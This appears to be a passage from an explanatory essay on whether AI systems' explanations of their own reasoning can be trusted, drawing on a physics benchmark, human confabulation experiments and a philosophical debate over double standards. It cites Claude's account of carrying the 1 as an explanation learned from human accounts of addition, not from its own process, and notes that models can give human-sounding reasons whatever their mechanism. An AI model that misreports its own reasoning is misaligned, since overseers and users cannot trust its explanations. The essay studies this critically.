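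Even near-perfect scores don't establish how a model solves problems. GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems without internet access, and Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised much of the research literature. Many of the problems were variations on published calculations, so memory must have helped, but it can't be the whole explanation because the answers were new. One problem required adapting equations from five dimensions to four. Two weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while GPT-6 Astra adapted them. This is some evidence that GPT-6 Astra could work with the formulas as well as recall them, but it is little evidence of how it did so.

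Chandra and colleagues also think that solving such problems is only part of what physicists do. In their experience, current AI agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when they get stuck. A physicist who could solve 49 of these problems would probably be good at both, because people usually learn these skills together. An AI system can solve the problems without having the other two skills, so a high score is weaker evidence of those skills in an AI system than in a person.

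### Do people explain themselves any better?

Critics who call AI explanations unfaithful often assume that people can say why they did something. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour from plausible theories about why someone would act that way, rather than from observing their own thinking.

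In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned details that only the rejected face had.

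This resembles Claude's account of carrying the 1, which came from learning how people explain addition. Demanding that a language model report its own processes perfectly because people supposedly do would be an example of Buckner's bias. But the human results don't make the model's account any more accurate, and they are a reason to distrust both the model's account and people's.

Philosophers disagree about whether we should demand more explanation from AI than from people. In 2019 Zerilli and colleagues argued that critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard. When a judge or a doctor explains a decision, we accept reasons in terms of beliefs and goals, and don't ask about neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations at a similar level should usually be enough for AI. Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is justified in some situations.

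Zerilli and colleagues are right that demanding a complete account of every weight would be unreasonable, and that a strict rule could leave decisions with people who are less accurate and just as opaque. But we have good reason to demand more evidence that an AI system's stated reasons are faithful than we demand for a person's. We know a great deal about how people behave, so even partly invented reasons help us predict what a person will do next. We have less experience with AI systems, and a language model can learn to give human-sounding reasons whatever its mechanism is. An AI system's mistakes can also affect more people, because a bank can use the same program for every applicant in the country, while a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applicants at one branch.

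Better evidence is also easier to get for a program than for a person. If a bank says it refused Ana a loan because of her missed payment, it can run her application through the program again without the missed payment and see whether the decision changes. It can't run the same test on a loan officer, who will remember the first decision.
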